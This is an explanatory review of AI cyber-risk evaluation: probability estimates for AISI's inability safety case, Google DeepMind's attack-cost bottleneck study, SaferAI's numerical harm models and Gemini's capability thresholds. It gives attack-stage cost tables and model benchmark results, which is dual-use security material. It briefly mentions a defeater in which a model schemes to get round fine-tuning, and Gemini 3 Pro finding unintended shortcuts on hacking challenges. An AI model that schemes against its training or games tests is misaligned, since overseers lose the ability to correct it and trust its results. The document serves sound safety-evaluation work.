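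The same arithmetic applies to the branch that ends in a test score. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of five claims: that it has identified the right risk models, that the tasks are representative, that the baseline is accurate, that the test set-up is suitable, and that it brought out the model's full ability. If the claims are independent, the developer can be only 59% sure that all five are true.

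These figures probably understate how much confidence a good safety case deserves. The calculation treats the elements as independent, but the same competent team might be responsible for several of them. Each assumption a developer writes down also lowers the total, while one it forgets does not, so a more thorough safety case scores worse. Barrett and colleagues add that a claim supported by several different kinds of evidence could deserve more confidence than one that depends on an unbroken chain of argument. A developer could also be more confident in a more modest claim, for instance that harm above a certain amount has less than a certain probability.

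Even so, the authors agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the method can't produce a trustworthy figure for overall confidence. They found it more useful for comparisons. In their example, resolving the doubt about monitoring would raise the total from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the one about the shutdown would raise it only to 0.20, so a safety team could reasonably work on monitoring first. Other researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about safety cases and found that 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

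Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they estimated the probabilities using 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told each to play a role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies produced estimates, received a summary of one another's answers and revised their own over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, this panel was better calibrated than the forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often things happened.

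The panel then estimated how likely eight of the template's defeaters were to hold. It put seven between 62% and 73%, with attackers' private data the highest, and the eighth, a model scheming to get round fine-tuning, at 19%. The estimates varied little over ten runs, but that shows only that one model gives similar answers when asked repeatedly. Unlike the forecasting questions, the defeaters had no known answers to check the estimates against. The authors expected developers to use human experts for the time being, perhaps with help from AI.

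They also found that novel attacks pose a problem that better estimates would not solve. If a developer isn't sure its monitoring will catch every attack, Assurance 2.0 requires it to assess the risk from any it misses. But Goemans and colleagues proposed monitoring because nobody could foresee novel attacks or say how much harm they would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that society could withstand or recover from such an attack, though they don't develop the idea.

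The paper's most practical recommendation is that people outside the company should look for defeaters. A developer writing a safety case wants to reach a particular conclusion, as a defence lawyer does, and needs an opponent who wants the opposite. The paper's checklist for these reviewers includes checking whether "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than further down, which is close to the mismatch in the template's own wording.

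### What happened to the apprentice baseline

The template suited models that failed most of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, since a developer could plausibly claim that such a model was well below an apprentice. By late 2025, the best models' success rate on those tasks had risen to 50%. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 85% on them, according to the news site The Decoder, and completed 73% of expert-level tasks, according to AISI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed 99% of tasks at the practitioner level, between apprentice and expert, and 71.4% of expert-level tasks.

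The figures for different levels aren't directly comparable because AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on apprentice-level tasks and up to 50 million on expert-level ones. With the larger budget, the model could probably score well above its 85% on apprentice-level tasks.

These percentages also don't show exactly when models passed the template's baseline. The template requires comparing models with the scores apprentices actually achieve, and a real apprentice would presumably fail some of the tasks that AISI grades as apprentice-level. The definition of that level has also varied, since the *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes apprentice-level tasks as needing less than a year's experience, while the template and AISI's July 2026 analysis give one to three years. Still, a model that solves 73% of expert-level tasks would almost certainly exceed any apprentice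 baseline.

AISI's shorter tests can no longer measure how far the best models exceed the baseline. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and progress with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was faster still. Only six tasks in the set would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the smaller token budget.

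A developer could keep the template and raise the baseline from apprentice to practitioner or expert, but the argument would be harder to manage. With the apprentice baseline, the developer can infer from a model's failure at the easiest attacks that it will fail at harder ones. Once a model succeeds at the easiest attacks, the developer has to identify and test the harder ones individually, including attacks on defended systems, which CTFs don't represent.

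The original template may still work for weaker models, but not for long after it stops working for the leading ones. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best downloadable models performed about as well on its cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

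## Google DeepMind's study of attack-chain bottlenecks

A developer whose model already succeeds at easy attacks has to decide which harder tasks to test. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes choosing tasks from the stages of an attack that are so expensive that a model able to do them cheaply would change who attacks or how often.

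The study starts from the premise that people are protected partly because cyberattacks are expensive. Finding a zero-day can take specialists months, so mostly well-funded groups have done it. If a model did much of that work, that protection would disappear. The study compares its method to measuring inflation, where statisticians price a representative basket of goods year after year. Its basket contains typical cyberattacks, and the aim is to estimate how much cheaper each new model makes them.

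### Choosing the attacks

Google DeepMind began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, had collected these attempts along with a large set of other incidents. The researchers prioritized attacks that seemed likely and would do great harm, and judged likelihood by how known, well-resourced hacking groups were using AI.

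They settled on seven kinds of attack:

- phishing, which uses deceptive messages
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which secretly intercept communications
- SQL injection, which smuggles database commands in through a website
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

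The 12,000 attempts show what attackers tried with the models they had, so they are weaker evidence of what the same people would do with a much better model.

Google DeepMind's researchers listed likely bottlenecks for each kind of attack, drawing on the security firm Mandiant's detailed reconstructions of real intrusions. In phishing, for example, the attacker has to gather information about the target and prepare a malicious link or attachment. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker's main difficulty is generating enough traffic and sustaining it while defenders respond. The researchers considered how much time, labour and expertise each stage takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. These lists are plausible, but they don't show which bottlenecks matter most.

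### Costing each stage

The researchers picked thirteen attacks since 2010 that caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. These include Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, WannaCry, NotPetya, the 2017 Equifax data breach and the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign.

Ten offensive security experts from Google then estimated what it would take to repeat them. They assumed the attacker was a Google security expert of median skill with no AI tools. Each expert gave a range for the working days and direct spending required at each stage of two attacks. Seven attacks were each estimated by two experts, who read each other's reasoning and could revise their own. The other six were each estimated by one expert, with anonymous comments from a second.

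Google DeepMind divided attacks into the seven stages of a model by the defence company Lockheed Martin. It converted working days into dollars at a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
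| Weaponization | Makes or adapts the malicious code | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets the code to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run the code | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, destroys or disrupts | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

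Some of these average shares are below the 10% that defines a bottleneck. The shares add up to about 100%, so they are probably averages over all thirteen attacks, including those where the stage was cheap. The $525,000 average for the last stage comes almost entirely from SolarWinds. Without that case, the average falls to $16,500 and the share to 11%, so averages over so few attacks are not very reliable.

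The result for weaponization looks more reliable, since it was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. The average cost of weaponization would pay one expert for about five months at the salary the study uses. That is a lot of work but very little money compared with the damage such attacks do. The gang that attacked Change Healthcare could have paid for every stage in the table many times over with its ransom. If such gangs rarely mount attacks like NotPetya, a shortage of skilled people or a lack of motive is a more likely reason than the price.

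Weaponization takes the median Google expert months, so a model that does it in a day would be a great speedup. A novice couldn't do it in any amount of time, and the survey has no figure for that. Rodriguez and colleagues count expertise and the difficulty of scaling among an attacker's costs, but the experts estimated only days and money. Their estimates are therefore most useful for judging how much a model would help people who are already skilled.

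The numbers could also mislead a developer who is worried about attacks on many targets. An attacker can often reuse malicious code but has to study each new target separately. If the code worked unchanged against ten targets, weaponization would still cost about $207,000 at the study's averages, while reconnaissance would rise to $448,000. A model that only automated reconnaissance would then save the attacker more than one that only wrote malware.

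### Fifty challenges

After identifying the bottlenecks, Google DeepMind chose 50 CTFs that test the skills needed to overcome them. The challenges came from a private library owned by the security firm Pattern Labs, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Some required the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single service, while others required it to work without alerting security software or to reach a goal in a simulated network. Two were trivial checks that the model could follow instructions, eight were easy, 28 were medium and 12 were hard.

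Google DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, and allowed it 30 commands per attempt. According to the paper's results section, the model solved 11 challenges: both trivial ones, four easy, four medium and one hard. The introduction gives a count of 12, with six easy ones and no hard ones. The model therefore failed at 35 or 36 of the 40 medium and hard challenges, depending on the count.

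Its success rate varied a good deal by skill:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6% |

The model often got the syntax of a command wrong, or kept trying small variations on a generic approach. The authors suspect that it did better at staying hidden because those challenges required fewer long sequences of exact commands. If so, part of the difference comes from the test format rather than the model's grasp of each skill.

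The 40% score is less alarming when the scores are compared with the costs. The researchers place the skill of staying hidden mainly in installation and in command and control, which together account for less than 10% of the average attack's cost, so the model was best at the work where its help would save an attacker the least. Yet they also conclude that other evaluations neglect evasion and persistence, where AI could be a substantial threat. The cost comparison doesn't capture this threat fully, because an attacker who hides well will succeed more often even if hiding was never expensive.

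Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a high-impact one. This inability argument soon went out of date. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published eight months after the paper, states that Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 hard challenges and that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google's experts included two challenges on which Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut, because they thought it could probably have solved them properly.

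Some of the improvement may be due to better elicitation, because the test conditions had also changed. Google prompted the newer model to plan and revise its plans, let it search the web, and counted a challenge as solved if any of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded.

Google had expected the original challenges to become too easy, so it had worked with the same outside firm on 13 harder ones. Each simulates a complete attack, and together they cover all seven kinds of attack in the paper. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The best models didn't keep failing at such tasks for long, since Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step range the following April.

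### What a threshold designer gains

Suppose a model's score on a general hacking benchmark rises from 20% to 60%. The model has clearly improved, but the score doesn't show whether any real attack has become easier. A bottleneck analysis can link the score to real attacks. For example, it might show that the benchmark tests a skill attackers need at a stage that accounts for a third of an attack's cost. If the model can do that work, the attack becomes cheaper, so more people can attempt it or the same people can attempt it more often.

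The analysis also gives developers a reason to worry less about some scores. A model that performed installation perfectly but did nothing else would reduce the average cost by about 3%.

Google later revised the method by adding an estimate of how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. It also grouped the skills under reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. The natural way to combine the two estimates is to multiply each stage's share of the cost, *s*, by the fraction that AI could automate, *a*, and add up the results:

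Reduction in cost = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s₇a₇

For example, if a model could automate half of weaponization and half of reconnaissance, the average attack would cost about 28% less, excluding the cost of running the model.

It is hard to estimate *a* from a test score. A model that solves 30% of malware challenges doesn't necessarily do 30% of a malware developer's work, because the challenges it fails may represent the part that takes most of the time. Google relies on the judgement of security experts, who review the results and decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

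A designer also has to decide how large a cost reduction is too large. Making a $500,000 attack 28% cheaper would probably attract few new attackers, while making it a hundred times cheaper might attract many. A designer can't set the threshold from costs alone, so *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also estimates how many more attackers and attempts AI would bring.

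Other developers have taken up the general idea. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended that companies carry out bottleneck assessments, and listed what these should cover:

- planning an attack
- discovering a zero-day
- developing complex malware
- gaining further access inside a system
- attacking a hardened target autonomously

The question for each is whether the model provides uplift by doing significantly better than other available resources. The Forum based its recommendations on discussions among its member companies' experts, not on a cost analysis. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold.

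### Bottlenecks that move and attacks nobody could afford

Relieving one bottleneck turns other stages into bottlenecks. If a model made weaponization free, the average attack would still cost almost two-thirds as much as before. Exploitation's share of the cost would rise from 10% to 15%, and delivery's from 8% to 13%, putting both above the study's 10% threshold on average. A developer who had tested only weaponization would not know how the model performed at the stages that now held attackers back.

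The new bottleneck may be outside the attack chain. Lockheed Martin's seven stages end when the attacker achieves the objective, but thieves such as those who robbed Binance still have to keep the money. A model good at laundering cryptocurrency could make such thefts more attractive without doing any hacking.

Rodriguez and colleagues expected attackers to adapt and planned to keep updating their attack chains and tests. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends updating threat models as evidence of misuse comes in. Updates help only if they come before the release of the model that moves the bottleneck. A developer could do better by working through the table in advance, assuming that each laborious stage in turn takes no effort, and testing whichever stage would then take the most.

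Historical costs have a more serious limitation, because somebody could afford every one of the thirteen attacks. A group that wanted to disable a hundred power companies at once, each with different equipment, might need a hundred skilled teams. No one has tried such an attack for that reason, so no record shows what it would cost. If models could do the work of those teams, the attack might become possible, but a developer studying past incidents would get no warning. Google DeepMind intended its basket to include anticipated attacks as well as familiar ones, but the thirteen it costed are all historical.

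The experts were also estimating the cost of repeating a known attack. They worked from detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done, while the original attackers had to discover what would work. The estimates therefore probably leave out much of the cost of inventing an attack, and a model might reduce that cost more than any other. Experts could estimate the cost of imagined attacks in the same way, but they would have no real case to check their figures against.

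Stages also affect one another, so a developer can't add up the results for each stage. Gemini 3 Pro solved almost all the hard challenges that tested individual tasks but none of those that required a whole attack. The individual tests made it look more capable than it was, perhaps because a small mistake early in an attack can ruin everything that follows.

They can also make a model look less capable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates an attacker's chance of success at each stage, and these chances multiply to 8.4% for the whole attack. Cyber-range results for a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview suggest 60%. The paper treats the sevenfold gap as an open question. One possible explanation is that multiplying the chances ignores an agent's ability to go back and try another route when a stage fails. Another is that the range is easier than a real network.

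A developer therefore needs both kinds of test, and which one matters more depends on who is attacking. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses CTFs to measure how much a model helps a person at each stage, and complete attacks to measure what it can do alone. Skilled attackers can connect the stages themselves, so they could benefit from a model that solves 11 of 12 hard tasks even if it never finishes an attack. Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 complete attacks, which was good evidence that it couldn't replace skilled attackers but much weaker evidence that it couldn't save them months of work.

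## SaferAI's numerical models of expected cyber harm

Google DeepMind's study estimates what each stage of an attack costs, but a developer also needs to know how much more damage attackers would do with a new model. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, tried to estimate this in dollars per year. Its December 2025 paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray et al.), contains nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the general method. Barrett had earlier led the attempt to put probabilities on AISI's inability template.

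### The formula

Each risk model multiplies four quantities:

Expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability of success takes the most work to estimate. SaferAI breaks an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. SaferAI keeps only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. To get the attacker's overall chance of success, it multiplies the chances of succeeding at each stage, given success at the stage before.

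In an invented example, ten gangs each make 50 attempts a year, and a successful attack does $1 million of damage. The attack has four stages, with chances of success of 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9:

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.072

The gangs' 500 attempts therefore lead to an average of 36 successes and $36 million in damage. The table shows how these figures change if AI helps in different ways.

| Change due to AI | Chance of success | Expected harm per year |
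|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | $36 million |
| Second stage rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.144 | $72 million |
| Last stage rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.08 | $40 million |
| Gangs increase from 10 to 30 | 0.072 | $108 million |
| Gangs increase to 30 and second stage rises to 0.4 | 0.144 | $216 million |

If attackers get through a stage with probability *p*, improving that stage alone can multiply the expected harm by at most 1/*p*. Here that limit is five times for the second stage and 1.11 times for the last, so the harm would rise by only 11% even if attackers always succeeded at the last stage. Doubling their chance of success at the weakest stage would double the harm.

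The number of attackers has no such ceiling. Thirty gangs do three times the damage of ten, even if the new gangs are no more skilled. AI might have led them to join by making another part of the business easier, such as negotiating ransoms. A threshold based only on a model's hacking ability would not account for this help.

### Nine kinds of attack

SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and method, then dropped combinations that were rare, unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. It classified attackers using five levels defined by RAND, from amateurs to the best state hacking units. The table's last column gives SaferAI's estimate of how late-2025 AI models would change the expected harm, compared with a world where AI doesn't help attackers.

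| Attacker | Attack | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Tricking a small firm into paying a false invoice | Rise, the largest of the nine |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data with bought passwords, then extortion | Rise |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords and selling them | Rise |
| Gang of about ten | Overwhelming a financial or internet company with traffic | Rise |
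| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against a small firm | Rise |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against a large firm | Fall |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Rise |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Rise |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Fall |

One of the combinations SaferAI dropped was an amateur attacking critical infrastructure, which is similar to the worked case in AISI's template. Amateurs generally can't do this today, so the starting number of attacks is roughly zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. SaferAI acknowledges that such cases need a different method. The nine models can therefore help a developer estimate how much existing kinds of attack might grow, but they can't show whether AI will let novices do something no novice has done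 before.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

SaferAI first estimated each quantity for attacks carried out without AI. For ransomware against small firms, its most likely values were 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $815,000 of damage per success. Their product is roughly $100 million of damage a year.

Some of these numbers required a lot of guesswork. To count the gangs, SaferAI assumed that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from its developers, and that 200 of them are gangs of about ten people. It then estimated how many of those 200 gangs attack firms of the right size, both steal and lock the victim's data, and break in through software flaws. This left about 10 gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

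An outside expert reviewed each set of starting values. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers read the numbers critically, though it comes from one person.

SaferAI then estimated how AI changes these values. Trials that compare attackers with and without AI would be the best evidence, but they are expensive and soon out of date, so SaferAI used two benchmarks instead. Cybench consists of 40 CTFs, and BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. SaferAI ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and chose a few as markers of capability. For each of these tasks, it asked experts how likely a gang would be to get through a given stage of the attack with full access to a model that can do that task and every easier one.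 The answers link benchmark results to probabilities.

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They discussed their answers in a workshop run by experienced forecasters, then revised them.

The experts disagreed about how much hacking skill matters. Some thought technical ability was not the main barrier to entering the ransomware business, since newcomers also need a reputation and sometimes a deposit. Others expected new gangs to manage without established partners. AI could allow more attempts by doing much of the slow technical work, but gangs might hold back to avoid police attention. Several experts also doubted that ransoms would rise much, because gangs already ask for what a victim can afford. If the doubters are right,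 a large improvement in a model's hacking ability would cause a smaller increase in harm.

The nine experts covered only the risk model for ransomware against small firms, because one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce estimates for all nine risk models, including that one, while playing the roles of five different security specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

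SaferAI could compare Claude with the human experts only on small-firm ransomware. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were often lower, by as much as 70%. The experts expected a much larger rise in total harm than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Claude also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable model, which was inconsistent because SaferAI had told it that the more capable model could also do all the easier tasks.

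Deciding which marker a real model has reached is also difficult. An OpenAI agent using the o3 model had solved five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would bring the total to 120, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to do the first 14 tasks and nothing harder.

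An attacker could still use the agent for the kind of task ranked 41st. The procedure assumes, much as the inability template does, that models master tasks in order of difficulty. The agent's results contradict that assumption. The authors describe the procedure as imperfect.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Multiplying everyone's best guesses would hide how unsure they were, so SaferAI turned each estimate into a spread of possible values. For probabilities it used a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of gangs, it used a related curve called a PERT distribution, whose mean is:

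Mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to estimate yearly harm. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. Drawing all the values in each run from one expert preserves any tendency for a person who is pessimistic about one quantity to be pessimistic about the others.

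The width of an expert's range can change the result as much as the best guess does. Suppose one estimator thinks the most likely number of gangs is 10, with a range of 2 to 60. The formula gives a mean of 17. A second estimator also thinks 10 is most likely but gives a range of 5 to 15, so the mean is 10 and expected harm is about 40% lower.

Something like this happened in the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce harm. Claude's stated reason was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But SaferAI found that Claude had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the means. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

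### What AI changes most

The paper gives full figures for ransomware against small firms. Each table cell shows the most likely value, followed by the 5th to 95th percentile range. The figures with AI are Claude's estimates.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI of late 2025 | With AI that can do every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
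| Chance of getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Chance of moving through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Chance of locking the victim's data | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
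| Victim's recovery cost | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |

The number of gangs rises most, by about three-quarters with the most capable AI. The chance of success at any one stage rises by no more than 28%, but the gains multiply across the five stages, so the chance of a successful attack roughly doubles, going by the most likely values. A developer that looked at each stage separately might conclude that its model made little difference.

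The simulation put the most likely yearly harm at $103 million with the AI of late 2025, with a range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that can do every benchmark task, the most likely figure was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. Each range is far wider than the difference between the two most likely figures. Neither figure is comparable with the $100 million estimate for a world without AI, because SaferAI calculated that estimate by simple multiplication.

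The last column of the table was a forecast in December 2025. Claude Mythos Preview's test results four months later suggest that it is now closer to what attackers could do with unrestricted access to the best models.

Across all nine risk models, none of the four quantities in the formula accounted for most of the change. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because Claude predicted that more attempts would raise the risk of detection and require more infrastructure. According to the paper's summary, AI helps most at the stages of getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The results section also lists gaining higher privileges and moving through the network.

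The models don't show AI consistently helping weak attackers more than strong ones. SaferAI also compared attacks on small and large targets to see whether AI would let the same attackers attack larger ones. It found no clear evidence of this for ransomware and mixed evidence for electricity companies. These results don't support a threshold that covers only help to novices or only the scale of attacks, but they are weak evidence because they come almost entirely from Claude.

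The models also leave out things that could change the totals a great deal. They assume that attackers get past an AI developer's safeguards and that defenders don't respond with new measures. Both assumptions raise the estimated harm. But SaferAI asked for estimates of average damage, and these may be too low because people find it hard to allow for rare disasters when estimating an average.

That omission is a problem for anyone setting a threshold for catastrophes. An expected harm of $100 million a year could mean a hundred attacks a year that cost $1 million each, or one attack as costly as NotPetya every hundred years. Only an attack on the scale of NotPetya could reach SB 53's damage threshold for a single incident. The paper suggests modelling rare disasters separately and notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

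### Other numerical models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, counts only a small number of publications as the foundation for this kind of work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, uses a formula much like SaferAI's but subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway:

Added harm = (attacks × chance of success × damage per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

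It does this for each route by which AI could cause harm and adds up the results. In the invented example above, doubling the chance at the second stage would add $36 million a year. A regulator that wanted to set a limit in dollars would need this increase, because the total also includes attacks that don't involve AI.

The same paper's two estimates of an attacker's chance of success differ by a factor of seven, so the estimate of harm with AI would also differ by a factor of seven if nothing else changed.

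*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) proposes setting thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of others. SaferAI also uses them, mainly to organise its calculations. The January paper places more emphasis on updating the probabilities, so that a developer could start with experts' guesses and revise them as reports of real attacks come in.

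GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* concerns the kind of rare disaster that SaferAI's models mostly miss. It models how AI might help attackers build self-spreading, data-destroying programs like WannaCry and NotPetya. It identifies the main bottleneck as developing an exploit that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control, and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI ran a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos, so their estimates may already be too low.

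### Whether a threshold should be a number

Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk in the inability template because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably. SaferAI replies in an online essay, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, that thresholds in words have similar problems. People interpret them differently, and a company can easily revise its interpretation when a threshold becomes inconvenient. To apply OpenAI's High threshold, for example, someone has to decide which targets count as reasonably well defended and how much easier an attack has to become. Those decisions depend on guesses about attackers and their chances of success, and the threshold's wording doesn't reveal those guesses.

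The essay compares AI with nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had shown that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with minor faults. The commission later set a benchmark that a reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

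The comparison is limited because attackers, unlike a reactor, change their behaviour to make more money. In the comments on the essay, a critic argued that there would be many more attacks if they became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more if their losses grew. Multiplying fixed quantities misses both effects. The critic thought it would be more accurate to describe a new model to experts and ask them to estimate the total annual harm directly.

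SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total doesn't show where the harm comes from or why two experts disagree. The critic answered that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree about the risk model, which the organisers chose for them. SaferAI conceded that the fixed quantities were probably the method's biggest drawback and that it had not yet compared the two approaches. It hopes to use direct estimates of the total to check the detailed ones.

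Murray and colleagues' stronger argument for numbers is that numerical predictions can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and damage does not rise, its developers have to explain why. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase harm is much harder to refute. The test would still be imperfect because AI models and attackers' habits are both changing quickly, and Murray and colleagues accept that it would be hard to trace a change in attacks to a particular level of AI capability.

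SaferAI is right that stating a threshold in words doesn't avoid the guesswork. If OpenAI made a numerical estimate, it would also have to explain how nearly the same capability thresholds can suit its two very different levels of harm. But Goemans and colleagues doubted that anyone could tell whether a model exceeded a numerical limit, and SaferAI's own results support that doubt. If a regulator had set a limit of $500 million a year for ransomware against small firms, an estimate between $9 million and $1.7 billion would not have shown whether the AI of late 2025 exceeded it. A company could also have lowered its estimate by asking Claude instead of human experts.

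SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact figures, so the two sides disagree less than they first seem to. For now, the figures are more useful as evidence within a safety case than as a threshold. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another SaferAI paper, observes that researchers have often developed attack scenarios and numerical estimates separately, and it classes the inability template as work on scenarios. A developer using the template could add estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success at each stage and the damage they do. Critics could then identify which estimate they thought was wrong and calculate how much it affected the expected harm.

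## Google DeepMind's alert threshold for Gemini

Google DeepMind states its cyber threshold for Gemini models in words and has rewritten it twice since 2024. SaferAI objects to such thresholds because a company can reinterpret them when they become inconvenient. Google DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold, which should give warning before a model reaches the main one. Gemini models first passed the alert threshold in 2025.

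### From two cyber levels to one

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and publishes them in its Frontier Safety Framework. It defines each CCL by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so.

| Version | Cyber CCLs | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Autonomy: the model can fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security | Attacks that need no skilled person |
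| | Enablement: the model lets an amateur carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, for example on critical infrastructure | Help to novices |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Autonomy: as before | Attacks that need no skilled person |
| | Uplift: the model cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | Savings for any attacker |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Uplift: the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Extra harm |
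| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0 | Extra harm |

Version 2.0 no longer required the attacker to be an amateur. Helping an expert mount an attack for a tenth of the usual cost now counted as much as helping a novice mount one they couldn't have mounted before. The bottleneck study, which Google DeepMind published a month later, also measures attacks by their cost.

Going by that study's average costs, a model would have to do all the work of the five most expensive stages for free to cut the total cost to a tenth, leaving the attacker to pay only for installation and command and control. A model that did all the weaponization and reconnaissance for free would cut the total by only slightly more than half.

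Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced both levels with one, which a model reaches if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

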